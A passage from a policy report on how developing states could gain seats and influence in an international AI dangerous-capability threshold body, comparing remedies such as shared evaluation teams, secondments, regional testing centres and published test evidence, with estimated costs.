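Reserving roles for developing states could dilute the body's expertise, and Oweke warns that scientific bodies wither if they lose the balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. To reduce that risk, the body could hold everyone to the same standard of competence and reserve roles where developing states have knowledge it lacks, such as testing in several languages. But reserving only those roles would keep developing states out of the groups that decide which abilities count as dangerous. At least one reserved role should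 be in those groups, shared with an experienced convenor.

| Remedy | Step it helps with most | Yearly cost | Speed | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund with assessed or levied income | Preparing a position; submitting data | $17.6 million for ten shared teams | Two years or more | Governments never agree, or donors steer the work |
| Secondment | Preparing a position | About $115,000 a person | Within a year | The person stays abroad or cannot see sensitive tests |
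| Network membership with guaranteed access | Submitting data | Little beyond existing staff | Months, once members agree | Companies refuse access |
| Regional testing centre | Submitting data; drafting | About $1.8 million for ten states | Two to three years | The host dominates, or staff leave for better pay |
| Reserved drafting roles | Holding a drafting role | The time of one evaluator | Next appointments | The partner does the writing |

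Secondments, access rights and drafting roles are cheap, but they work only for states that already have evaluators. It therefore makes sense to pay for a few shared evaluation teams first, using donations if necessary, and then attach the cheaper measures to those teams. An official with a reserved role but nobody to run tests would be in much the same position as a delegate who joins a Codex working group without data.

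### Would published evidence do more than a seat?

Seats may be the wrong thing to fund. If a threshold body published its tests, logs and reasoning, a university in Accra or a journalist in Lima could find a mistake without being a member. This would avoid the choice between expertise and representation, and any number of people could take part. Sharing results would also save money. The Hugging Face article describes a common format for test records and estimates that using each costly result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined.

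However, publication would not remove the main expense, because someone still has to read the logs and collect evidence at home. Dropping the repeat tests and the travel cuts the single state's budget by only $80,000, or about 27 per cent. Publication would also leave out the most hazardous tests, and it would do little to change which dangers the body studied unless somebody inside took up the outsiders' concerns, as with written comments in Codex.

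A threshold body could deal with part of that problem by copying the IPCC's rule and requiring itself to reply in writing to anyone who submits a reasoned objection before a deadline. This would help the many states that will never have an evaluator, as well as those with a share in one. The body would need paid staff to write the replies.
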